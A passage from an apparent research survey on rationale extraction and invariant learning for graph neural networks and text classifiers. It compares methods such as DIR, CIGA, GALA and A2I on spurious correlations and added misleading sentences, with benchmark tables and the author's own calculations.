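| IRM, random groups | 42.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
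| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

DIR leads the ordinary GNN by four to six points, and more than half of that lead remains without the variance term. But no model reaches 50% even on balanced data, where there is no spurious correlation to learn, so the change in graph size probably causes much of the difficulty.

Rationale quality was measured as precision, the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif. DIR's precision was 25.7% on balanced data and 19.2% at b = 0.9, compared with 21.5% and 14.8% for the best pooling method. DIR does better than chance, since a house motif has six edges and the average test graph has 131, so random edges would score about 5% (own arithmetic). Still, about four of DIR's five top edges lie outside the motif, so a person reading these rationales would mostly see parts of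 the base graph.

The experiment also used knowledge of the spurious feature, because Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by using validation graphs without the correlation between motifs and bases. INVRAT's punctuation experiment had the same advantage.

On three datasets from other sources, DIR's gains varied:

| Dataset | What changes in the test | Ordinary GNN | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
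| MNIST-75sp, digits as graphs of image patches | Noise in node features | 12.7 | 20.4 |
| Graph-SST2, sentences as graphs of words | Number of edges per node | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Molhiv, molecules that may inhibit HIV | No shift added | 76.2 | 77.1 |

The figures are accuracies, except those for Molhiv, which are areas under the curve. The relative gain on the digit dataset is large, but random guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy.

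The rationales for these datasets are also large. They include 60% of the edges for sentences and 80% for digits and molecules. On Graph-SST2, the shortcut classifier reached 81.1% from the complement alone, about two points less than the rationale's classifier. The words that DIR left out therefore contain nearly as much evidence about sentiment as the ones it selected. They may be shortcuts that still work on the test sentences, but many are probably valid opinion words.

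### Replacing, contrasting and limiting information

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, developed a simpler swapping method called GREA, mainly for small datasets. Its selector gives every node v a probability mᵥ of belonging to the rationale. A second GNN reads the whole graph and computes the node vectors hᵥ, from which GREA forms two sums:

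rationale vector = Σ mᵥ hᵥ, complement vector = Σ (1 − mᵥ) hᵥ

It then adds the rationale vector of one graph to the complement vector of another and trains the predictor to output the rationale's original label. The predictor also learns from the rationale vector alone, and a penalty keeps the rationale close to a target size. The method uses no shortcut classifier or variance term.

These sums weaken the selection bottleneck. The second GNN mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbors before the mask applies, so a selected oxygen atom can carry information about a scaffold that the selector excluded. DIR avoids this by encoding the selected subgraph separately. The GREA paper presents the mixing as an advantage, because an atom's surroundings affect its chemistry, and attributes DIR's poor results on real molecules to the loss of this context.

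One task is to predict how easily oxygen passes through a polymer, using a dataset of 595 polymers. With the same type of GNN, GREA explained 94% of the variation between test polymers and DIR explained 14%. Adding GREA's kind of replacement to DIR raised its figure to 92%, while removing replacement from GREA lowered its figure to 46%. The polymers were split at random, so this is evidence that replacement helps when data are scarce, not that it makes a model robust to a change in the data. Liu and colleagues also tested GREA on seven molecule datasets whose test molecules have different scaffolds from the training molecules. It had the best score on all seven, but their tables don't include an ordinary GNN for comparison.

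*Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) mixes the complements of different graphs to create a wider range of replacements. It also refines the division between rationale and complement before predicting labels, and lets the size of the rationale vary. The refinement matters because more varied replacements help only if the selector has put the right nodes in the rationale.

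*Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses rationales to pre-train a GNN on graphs without labels. In its method, RGCL, a selector samples two rationales from the same molecule, and the GNN learns to give them similar representations and to give the rationales of other molecules different ones. This is meant to preserve meaningful parts that random deletion might destroy, such as the cyano group that makes a molecule toxic. But without labels, the selector can learn only what distinguishes one molecule from another, such as an unusual scaffold. RGCL also switches the selector off before the GNN learns its final task, so the classifier uses the whole graph and provides no rationale for its predictions.

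GSAT, the method by Miao and colleagues, removes the size limit, because groups that affect solubility range from a single chlorine atom to large ring systems. Its selector gives each edge a probability of being kept, and a random draw decides which edges the predictor sees. Training minimizes

−E[log P(Y | G_S)] + β E[KL(P(G_S | G) ‖ Q(G_S))]

where G is the full graph, G_S is the random subgraph, and Q is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the particular graph. Suppose Q keeps every edge with probability one half. An edge that the selector also leaves to a coin flip then costs nothing, while one that it always keeps costs one bit (own arithmetic). The selector will pay for certainty only where an edge improves the prediction enough.

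This limit removes a scaffold that adds no information about the label once the hydroxy group is known, but it may keep one that does, even if that information is spurious.

### Two ways for a scaffold to be spurious

In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) build their method, CIGA, around this distinction. In their first causal model, the environment and the causal part C together determine the spurious part S. For example, chemists might prefer a certain scaffold (S) for molecules with a hydroxy group (C). Once we know C, the scaffold adds no information about the label, just as the taste comment adds none once we know the smell comment. They call this case fully informative invariant features (FIIF).

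In the second model, the label affects S. For example, laboratories might make many variants of molecules that turned out to be active, so the label influences which scaffolds enter the dataset. S then carries extra information about the label even when we know C, as the overall verdict does in a beer review. This case is called partially informative invariant features (PIIF).

Maximizing mutual information can select the wrong subgraph in both cases. Under FIIF, a selector can replace part of the causal subgraph with an equally informative part of the scaffold. Under PIIF, adding the scaffold increases the mutual information. Suppose the causal part matches the label 80% of the time and the scaffold matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two agree, they match the label 97% of the time (own arithmetic), so a predictor does better with both.

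CIGA instead looks for what graphs with the same label have in common. Write Ĉ for the selected subgraph and C̃ for the subgraph selected from another training graph with the same label. The first version solves

max I(Ĉ; Y), where Ĉ maximizes I(Ĉ; C̃ | Y) among subgraphs of at most a given size

Two soluble molecules from different laboratories may share a hydroxy group but have different scaffolds, so selecting the hydroxy group makes them look most alike. A contrastive loss pulls together the selected subgraphs of graphs with the same label and pushes apart those of graphs with different labels.

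The second version, CIGAv2, can be used when the size of the causal subgraph is unknown. It rewards information about the label in the complement, which discourages the selector from moving the scaffold into the rationale. To keep the causal part from ending up in the complement, it requires the complement to contain less information about the label than the rationale does. By contrast, the text method MRD leaves as little information as possible in the unselected part.

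Chen and colleagues prove that both versions give the lowest worst-case risk under FIIF and PIIF. They assume that the training environments are the same size and that the causal features can be recovered from the graph. They also assume H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y), meaning that graphs with the same label vary no more in their causal part than in their spurious part.

They repeated the Spurious-Motif test with a different network:

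| Model | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| DIR | 58.7 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| CIGA, first version | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

CIGAv2 scores highest at every level, but DIR now scores below the ordinary GNN at each one. DIR's results are also unstable, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 points. The ordinary GNN's 49.6% at b = 0.9 is almost ten points above the score for DIR in the DIR paper. The choice of network and training procedure therefore seems to matter at least as much as DIR's swaps.

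Spurious-Motif is also easy in one respect, because the motif always determines the label and so predicts it better than the base does, even at b = 0.9. A network may learn the base first because the base is easier to recognize, but a criterion that prefers the most predictive subgraph would still choose the motif.

### When swapping strengthens the wrong feature

The main objection to these methods concerns data in which the spurious part predicts the label better than the causal part does. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) analyze this objection in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* using two-piece graphs, which join a causal piece to a spurious one. Each piece indicates the correct label with some probability, which is the same in every environment for the causal piece but varies for the spurious piece.

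Suppose a motif is the causal piece and matches the label 75% of the time. The base matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Swapping then works as follows:

1. Without environment labels, the model sees the pooled data, in which the motif is right 75% of the time and the base 85%.
2. The selector picks the base, because it predicts the label better.
3. The method treats the motifs as complements. It gives each base a motif from a random graph and keeps the label of the graph that the base came from.
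4. In the new graphs, the base still matches the label 85% of the time, but the motif now matches it only 50% of the time.

The swaps have destroyed the causal correlation and kept the spurious one. Before the swaps, the correct choice looked slightly worse than the wrong one, and now it looks useless. Counterfactual augmentation for text fails in the same way when rewriting the wrong words makes the spurious feature the better predictor. Adding more swaps or more varied complements doesn't help, since each new graph is built from the same wrong selection. If the selector picks the motif plus a piece of the base, the swaps preserve the spurious correlation of that piece too.

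Inferring environments isn't a general solution either. The survey *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (2022) describes one such method, GIL, which finds a possibly invariant subgraph, infers environment labels from the rest of the graph and trains all the parts together. Suppose the motif predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both environments, while the base does so 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, both are correct 80% of the time. A second dataset, in which the base is the cause and the motif's reliability varies, would have the same pooled distribution. Any algorithm given only the pooled graphs therefore fails on one of the two datasets, as Lin and colleagues proved for general data.

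Chen and colleagues derive two requirements. The first, variation sufficiency, resembles the two conditions by Lin and colleagues. Every spurious subgraph's link to the label must differ between at least two training environments, while the causal subgraph's link stays the same. The second, variation consistency, requires the causal subgraph to predict the label better than the spurious one in all training environments, or worse in all of them. The pair of datasets above violates this second requirement, because the motif is right 80% of the time in both datasets, while the base is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

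### A model that makes useful mistakes

Their remedy, GALA, trains an ordinary GNN as an assistant and uses its mistakes. If the training data mostly pair houses with grids and cycles with hexagons, the assistant may learn to classify any graph with a grid as a house. GALA then pulls together graphs with the same label but different assistant predictions, such as a house on a grid and a house on a hexagon. It also pushes apart graphs with different labels but the same prediction, such as a house on a grid and a cycle on a grid. The selector can meet both objectives by picking the motif.

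CIGA does not select among same-label graphs in this way. Suppose there are two labels, and the motif matches the label in 70% of graphs while the base matches it in 90%. Two random graphs with the same label then share a motif with probability 0.58 and a base with probability 0.82 (own arithmetic), so CIGA would prefer the base. If the assistant predicts from the base and is right about one graph in a same-label pair but wrong about the other, the two graphs have different bases, so only the motif can make them alike.

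Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds the causal subgraph under their two requirements and some further conditions. They also write that variation consistency resolves the counterexample by Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to do so completely. In that counterexample, the same pooled data fit two versions, each with a different feature as the cause. In both versions, one feature predicts the label better in every environment and the spurious feature's reliability varies, so both satisfy the two requirements (own reasoning).

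The two requirements therefore can't be enough for a method that sees only pooled data. The theorem also requires that the spurious parts of the graphs the assistant gets right carry no information about the spurious parts of those it gets wrong. If the theorem is correct, this condition must fail for one of the two versions, and we can't tell which from the pooled data. GALA depends on what the assistant learns, much as EIIL does. When the causal part is easiest to learn, the assistant's mistakes may lead GALA to the wrong subgraph.

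The experiments on two-piece graphs included both situations. The column headings give the strength of the causal correlation, then that of the spurious one, and the figures are test accuracies in percent with three labels. "Selection only" is a select-then-predict GNN trained purely for accuracy:

| Model | 0.8 against 0.6 | 0.8 against 0.7 | 0.8 against 0.9 | 0.7 against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
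| Ordinary GNN | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Selection only | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

The results for swapping agree with the argument against it. GREA does well when the causal part of the graph predicts the label better than the spurious part, but no better than selection alone, and it does worse than even the ordinary GNN when the spurious part predicts better. GIL, which infers environments, follows nearly the same pattern.

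GALA succeeds in all four columns, which the pooled correlations alone wouldn't allow in general. The test doesn't include the impossible case, in which two datasets have the same two correlation strengths but the roles of cause and shortcut are reversed. Differences in the shapes of the pieces, or settings chosen on validation graphs, may have helped GALA tell the cause from the shortcut.

### Using real environment labels

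The example with two 80% features becomes solvable with environment labels. The base is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so when predicting from the base, knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.047 bits. For the motif, the reduction is zero (own arithmetic). INVRAT's penalty could therefore separate the two features, although the penalty would be as weak as it was for the planted punctuation.

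The CIGA paper argues that such labels are expensive because dividing graphs into meaningful environments takes expert knowledge. This is less true of drug data, where the experiment that produced a measurement is usually on record and a program can compute a molecule's scaffold or size. But a scaffold is part of the input, so if it is used as the environment label, INVRAT's penalty is zero for any rationale that contains it. The word lists for toxic tweets have the same problem.

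A different constraint, the stated goal of Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, would avoid this by requiring the rationale itself to be independent of the environment, Ĉ ⊥ E. This rules out the scaffold, but it also rules out a hydroxy group that is more common in one laboratory's molecules than in another's. Arjovsky and colleagues criticized domain adaptation methods for the same reason. The CIGA paper avoids the conflict by assuming that the environment never affects C.

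The comparisons with IRM provide little evidence about the value of environment labels, because Wu and colleagues and the CIGA paper both used random groups of graphs as IRM's environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned against random groups, so it isn't surprising that IRM scored about as well as an ordinary GNN in most of these tests.

### Drug molecules and other benchmarks

DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting how strongly a molecule acts on a biological target. In its three splits, the test molecules differ from the training molecules in experiment (assay), scaffold or size. In the 2022 comparison, DIR scored below an ordinary GNN on all three splits, by 3.5 to 6.3 points of area under the curve. CIGAv2 scored above the ordinary GNN on all three, but by at most 1.4 points. An ordinary GNN scored 14 to 19 points higher when it was trained and tested on shuffled data, which has no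 shift, so CIGAv2 recovers only a small part of the loss.

The 2023 comparison used two measures of drug activity, EC50 and Ki. The figures are again areas under the curve, in percent:

| Model | EC50, assay | EC50, scaffold | EC50, size | Ki, assay | Ki, scaffold | Ki, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 76.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| Selection only | 73.0 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
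| GREA | 66.9 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 |
| GSAT | 76.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| GIL | 70.6 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
| CIGA | 75.0 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| GALA | 77.6 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 77.9 | 73.2 | 77.4 |

GREA scores below the ordinary GNN on all six splits, and GSAT scores below it on five. CIGA scores higher than the GNN on three splits and lower on the other three. Only GALA scores higher on all six, by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and the smallest of these leads are within the variation between runs. The researchers who developed CIGA and GALA ran both comparisons, so an independent test would be more useful than another comparison by the same group.

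*GOOD* (2022) is a broader benchmark, with six datasets for classifying or scoring whole graphs. It separates two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the test graphs look different but the link between graph and label stays the same. In a concept shift, that link changes, for example because a base now goes with a different label. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the covariate version of the motif data, in which the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases and the test graphs have paths.

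On one of *GOOD*'s molecule datasets, split by size, DIR did well compared with other methods under a concept shift but failed under the corresponding covariate shift. This fits DIR's method, which swaps only complements from the training set. It can teach a model to ignore trees and ladders, but it gives the model no examples with paths. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding other likely bases from outside knowledge, which again requires knowing what the spurious features look like.

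Real changes may mix both kinds of shift. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that *GOOD* can create its pure shifts properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones. A new collection of molecules will probably contain both unfamiliar scaffolds and familiar ones whose link to the label has changed, and a method that handles one of these changes may still fail on the other.

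## Whether the selection bottleneck improves robustness

Selecting a rationale might by itself make a model more robust, because text that the predictor never reads can't mislead it directly. Or selection might help only when combined with a criterion, such as INVRAT's penalty, that steers the selector away from spurious features. The graph experiments give some reason to doubt that selection alone is enough. On two-piece graphs, a GNN trained only to select and then predict did worse than an ordinary GNN when the spurious piece predicted the label much better than the other piece did.

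Separating the effect of selection from that of the criterion requires training a full-text classifier and a select-then-predict model on the same data, each with and without the criterion. Comparing the two models without the criterion shows what selection does by itself, and comparing the two select-then-predict models shows what the criterion adds. The full-text classifier with the criterion shows whether selection is needed, since penalties like IRM's also apply to full-text models.

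The experiments in earlier sections mostly leave out at least one of the four:

| Experiment | Full-text | Full-text with criterion | Selector | Selector with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVRAT, beer reviews | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| INVRAT, planted punctuation | Published version only | No | Yes | Yes |
| INVRAT, toxic tweets | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SSR, SST-2 reviews | No | No | Yes | Yes |
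| DIR, Spurious-Motif | Yes | IRM, random groups | Yes | Yes |

The main tables in the preprint by Chang and colleagues include no full-text classifier. On the reversed punctuation, INVRAT scored 87.05% and RNP scored 72.25%, which is good evidence that the penalty improves robustness, but not that selection does. In the toxic-language study, the lower false positive rates could come from either the penalty or selection. Wu and colleagues come closest to the full comparison in their work on graphs, but they gave IRM random groups as environments, and IRM's penalty differs from DIR's.

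The missing model would need an encoder in place of INVRAT's selector, to turn the whole review into a vector that both predictors read. If the predictors read the full review directly, the entropy gap would depend only on the data, and training couldn't reduce it. With the encoder in place, the penalty could push it to leave spurious information out of the vector (own reasoning).

### Added sentences

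A spurious feature is easiest to block when it is separable, meaning that a mask can remove it without removing anything useful. One example is a sentence that someone adds to a finished review. If the selector chooses the same words with or without that sentence, the predictor receives the same words and should give much the same answer. But the selector also processes the added sentence, so the protection depends on the sentence not changing which words are selected.

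Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this on five tasks. In FEVER, the model judges whether a passage supports a claim. In MultiRC, it judges whether an answer to a question is right, and in SQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question. The other two tasks are predicting the appearance rating of beers and the cleanliness rating of hotels. The full-text classifier was BERT. The two select-then-predict models, VIB and SPECTRA, each used one BERT network to select and another to predict, with no invariance or causal criterion. VIB is the information bottleneck model that served as a baseline for causal rationalization. SPECTRA finds its mask by solving a constrained optimization problem instead of sampling.

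They added text only to the test inputs. Random words and random Wikipedia sentences lowered most scores by just one or two points, even for the full-text classifier. Misleading sentences did much more damage. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." A positive beer review got "The tea looks horrible." The table gives accuracy before and after adding a misleading sentence, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. For SQuAD, the figures are F1 scores for the answer:

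| Task | Full-text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the size of the drop, which is smaller for the selectors on four of the five tasks. On the beer reviews, SPECTRA lost 5.7 points, compared with 34.3 for the full-text classifier. The exception is the hotel reviews, where the selectors lost 34.8 and 43.2 points and the full-text classifier lost 20.2.

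The scores after the attack are less favorable to selection. On SQuAD, both selectors have smaller drops than the full-text classifier but still score lower, because they started lower. On MultiRC, all three models score within a point of each other. On FEVER, VIB beats the full-text classifier by almost five points, while SPECTRA scores slightly below the classifier. These scores give a strong reason to prefer both selectors under attack only on the beer reviews.

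The hotel result seems to depend on the wording of the attack. When the added sentence said that "my car" was dirty or clean, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the sentence said the car was old or new, VIB selected the adjective half the time. The VIB model trained on beer selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. "Dirty" is the kind of word that decides a cleanliness rating, so a selector that has learned which adjectives matter will select it unless it has also learned to identify what the adjective describes.

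VIB's F1 on SQuAD also depended on the position of the misleading sentence, falling from 77.1 to 40.9 when it came first but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector learns from the dataset to favor certain positions, as full-text models also do.

A breakdown of the FEVER results supports the idea that selection protects the predictor when the selector leaves out misleading text. With the misleading sentence at the start, VIB selected it in 56% of cases and was right in about 79% of those. When VIB left the sentence out, it was right about 87% of the time, close to its 87.8% on unaltered inputs (own arithmetic). The inputs in the two groups may differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the gap.

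None of these added sentences appeared in training, so the selector never learned to pick them. The planted punctuation did predict the label in training. A selector can therefore ignore an unfamiliar sentence about tea and still pick a planted comma. The added-text results measure robustness to distractors that are new at test time, and they provide little evidence about robustness to correlations that hold in training and later reverse.

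### Teaching the selector what to ignore

Training the selector on human rationales did not make VIB more robust. When Chen and colleagues tried it, VIB selected more of the sentences that annotators had marked, but also more of the misleading ones. On MultiRC, its overlap with the annotations rose from 15.8 to 36.1, and the share of misleading sentences it selected rose from 35.8% to 58.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision can make the drop in score under attack worse. But the scores after the attack hardly changed on any of the three tasks with rationale supervision (on SQuAD, VIB scored 56.5 with or without it), so the larger drop comes mainly from higher scores on unaltered inputs.

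Direct training on what to leave out worked better. In a method called augmented rationale training (ART), Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. They also applied ART to a full-text classifier with an extra output that marks rationale sentences. That classifier receives the same training signal, but its prediction still uses the whole passage. The table gives accuracy after the attack:

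| Model | FEVER | FEVER with ART | MultiRC | MultiRC with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text, human rationales | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| VIB | 82.6 | 87.0 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VIB, human rationales | 81.4 | 86.1 | 63.7 | 65.7 |

This is close to the four-way comparison, with ART in place of an invariance criterion. Among the models trained on human rationales, ART adds 4.7 and 2.0 points for VIB but only 1.6 and 0.8 for the full-text classifier. A bottleneck seems to help a model use information about what to ignore. Part of the difference could arise because the selector has its own BERT network, while the full-text classifier uses one network for both tasks. It is surprising that random Wikipedia sentences help at all against sentences written to resemble the question.

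Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, gave the selector a more specific signal. They created misleading sentences automatically, for example by turning a claim that FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000 into one about "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne" and 1998. They inserted these sentences into training passages and told the selector which tokens belonged to them. The loss is

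H_c(Y, Ŷ) + λ₁ H_c(r, m) + λ₂ ‖m‖

where r is one for every original token and zero for every attack token, and m is the selector's mask. The usual defense is data augmentation, which trains a full-text classifier on attacked examples without marking the attack. They tried it with one attacked copy of each training example and with ten. The table gives scores on attacked test inputs, as accuracy for MultiRC and FEVER and F1 for SQuAD. RoBERTa is a later model of the same kind as BERT:

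| Training | BERT, MultiRC | BERT, FEVER | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, MultiRC | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text, no attacks | 62.6 | 78.9 | 62.8 | 76.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Full-text, one copy | 61.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 92.7 | 90.4 |
| Full-text, ten copies | 65.9 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| Selector, attack tokens marked | 66.2 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 93.4 | 91.4 |

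The selector has the highest score in every column. On average, it beats augmentation with one copy by 2.4 points and the better of the two augmentation baselines by about 1.5 (own calculation). Most of the improvement over the undefended classifier therefore comes from training on attacks, which doesn't require a selector.

The remaining gain has more than one possible cause. The selector learned from labels marking the position of every attack token, which the full-text classifiers never received. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a selector on attacked examples without these labels, or a full-text classifier that predicts the labels as an extra task, so their results can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the labels. The select-then-predict models also use two pretrained networks, while the baselines use one.

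The trained selector dropped at least 94% of the attack tokens on MultiRC and FEVER. On SQuAD, where people had rewritten the test attacks, it dropped 72% with BERT and 84% with RoBERTa, although it had trained only on automatically generated attacks. It also kept at least 95% of the original text in every case, so it works as a filter but explains very little. With human rationales added as the target, the selector kept only 14% to 24% of the original text, and the effects on accuracy were mixed.

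Selectors trained on human rationales without attacked examples were a poor defense, keeping 60% to 92% of the attack tokens but only 8% to 18% of the other text. Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators mark the parts of a passage that resemble the question, and the attack sentences are designed to resemble it too. Their own method needs training examples in which the position of the attack is known. They tested it against only one type of attack and describe its performance against unknown types as an open question.

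### Features a mask can't remove

Many spurious features don't appear in a separate sentence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. A punctuation mark in a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, so a good model should ignore it. A negation word such as "not" is necessary, so even a perfect reader has to use it, but it is not sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it.

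Suppose every review describes the smell with one of four phrases: "good" in 40% of the training reviews, "not good" in 35%, "bad" in 20% and "not bad" in 5%. The word "not" then appears mostly in negative reviews (own arithmetic):

1. A mask that keeps only "not" allows 75% accuracy, because the predictor can answer "negative" whenever the word appears.
2. A mask that drops "not" and keeps the adjective allows only 60%, since "good" now covers both "good" and "not good".
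3. A mask that keeps both words allows 100%.

The best mask therefore keeps "not", and the predictor still has to learn how the word changes the meaning of a phrase. Suppose the predictor treats every phrase with "not" as negative and otherwise goes by the adjective. It classifies 95% of the training reviews correctly, but its accuracy falls to 75% if all four phrases become equally common. A full-text classifier with the same rule would have the same accuracy. Selection does not help here because the spurious correlation involves a word that the rationale needs.

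This distinction also affects how to judge attempts to remove spurious features. Researchers have found that a model's internal representations can still encode such features after debiasing, and Joshi and colleagues say their distinction helps explain why. If the feature is a negation word, for example, a model that no longer encoded it would be worse at its task.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares two meanings of "spurious" that lead to different conclusions about selection. Under the first, every correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Even the correlation between "delicious" and a positive review is then spurious, and a mask that removed all spurious words would leave little to select. Under the second, a correlation is spurious when it has no direct causal explanation. Rationalization methods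 generally rely on this second meaning, which allows a selector to keep "delicious" for a taste rating and drop it for an appearance rating.

Some properties of a text are spread throughout it. Suppose reviewers who share a recognizable writing style leave mostly negative reviews, and each word in that style makes a negative label 1.2 times as likely relative to a positive one. If the words count as independent evidence and both labels start out equally likely, any ten of them raise the probability of a negative label to 86% (own arithmetic). Selecting ten words from a 100-word review weakens this evidence but cannot remove it, whichever words are chosen. Dialect in the toxic-language data is at least partly a property of this kind.

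Length can pass through the bottleneck even more easily, because the predictor can infer it from the zeros that replace unselected words. Deleting the zeros wouldn't fully hide the length if the selector always keeps about 10% of the words, since longer reviews would still have longer rationales (own reasoning).

### Information in the choice of words

The selector's choice of words can also carry information about the label that the words themselves don't. Nearly every review contains a period, so finding one doesn't help predict the smell rating. But suppose half the reviews are positive, and the selector picks a period in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. A review with a selected period is then positive with probability 0.8, and knowing whether a period was selected gives about 0.28 bits of information about the label (own arithmetic).

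Liu and colleagues trace this selector-created correlation to a common mistake in interpreting the training data. The pairs of rationales and labels are samples from P(Z, Y | g), where g is the current selector, but people usually treat them as samples from P(Z, Y). A pattern that is independent of the label in the original reviews can become dependent on it once g chooses where to select the pattern. Training may then strengthen this dependence, because once the predictor treats a period as a positive sign, the selector can lower the loss by choosing more periods in positive reviews. In an example that Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, RNP's whole rationale for a beer's positive appearance rating was a single period.

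Robustness depends on which text the selector uses to select the period or leave it out. It might use the comment on smell, but it could just as well use the comment on taste. If it uses the comment on taste, a change to that comment changes the selection and therefore the prediction, even though the selection bottleneck keeps every word about taste from the predictor.

Liu and colleagues support this account with the random fragments from the discussion of causal rationalization, which came from a selector trained only with the length and continuity penalties. A new predictor reached about 95% training accuracy on these fragments, while a full-text classifier reached only about 58%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the new predictor must have learned meaningless patterns.

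The 58% may underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, since the full-text classifier wasn't trained on such broken text. But the trained predictor also did poorly on validation reviews, which suggests that its 95% didn't reflect real sentiment either. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor validation result to overfitting, which they say is easier with simple, meaningless patterns. This is plausible because the training set has about 30,000 reviews and a fragment of about 14 words is usually unique to its review, so a network can learn which label goes with each fragment without learning anything that applies to new ones.

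Overfitting differs from a selector-created code, however. The selector in this experiment never received labels, so it was not trained to treat positive and negative reviews differently. A code like the one with periods would also work on validation reviews, because the same selector would apply the same rule to them. This is how RNP kept its high accuracy when Liu and colleagues planted a code in its selector. Validation accuracy can therefore reveal a predictor that has memorized fragments, but not one that relies on a code. The code would fail only if the data changed in a way that altered what the selector bases it on.

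Their remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. With two labels, training alternates between two steps:

- The attacker selects words Z_A and learns to minimize H_c(1 − Y, Ŷ | Z_A), so that the predictor outputs the opposite label.
- The selector and predictor train as in RNP, and the predictor also learns to minimize H_c([0.5, 0.5], Ŷ | Z_A), so that it treats the attacker's words as uninformative.

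If the predictor treats periods as positive, the attacker can easily find a period in a negative review. The predictor then learns to ignore periods, and the selector no longer gains by choosing them. The attack is harder when the predictor relies on real praise for the smell, because a review with a negative smell score is unlikely to contain any.

Some reviews contain both praise and criticism, and there the attacker may select valid evidence. Liu and colleagues show that this weakens the predictor's confidence without reversing its answer. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector finds praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds it. The predictor's confidence that praise means a positive label settles at

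(P₁ + ½P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

This is 0.75 if praise is equally common in both kinds of review, and higher if it is more common in positive ones.

A2I raised F1 against the human annotations in all nine beer comparisons, shown here as RNP's score without and with it:

| Words selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
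| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 5.5 points, and stayed the same in the other. An attacker trained against ordinary RNP could usually reverse the prediction. Against A2I, it succeeded about half the time, as it would if it could find only neutral words. This is better evidence than the random fragments were that RNP's predictor learns patterns unrelated to the label's meaning.

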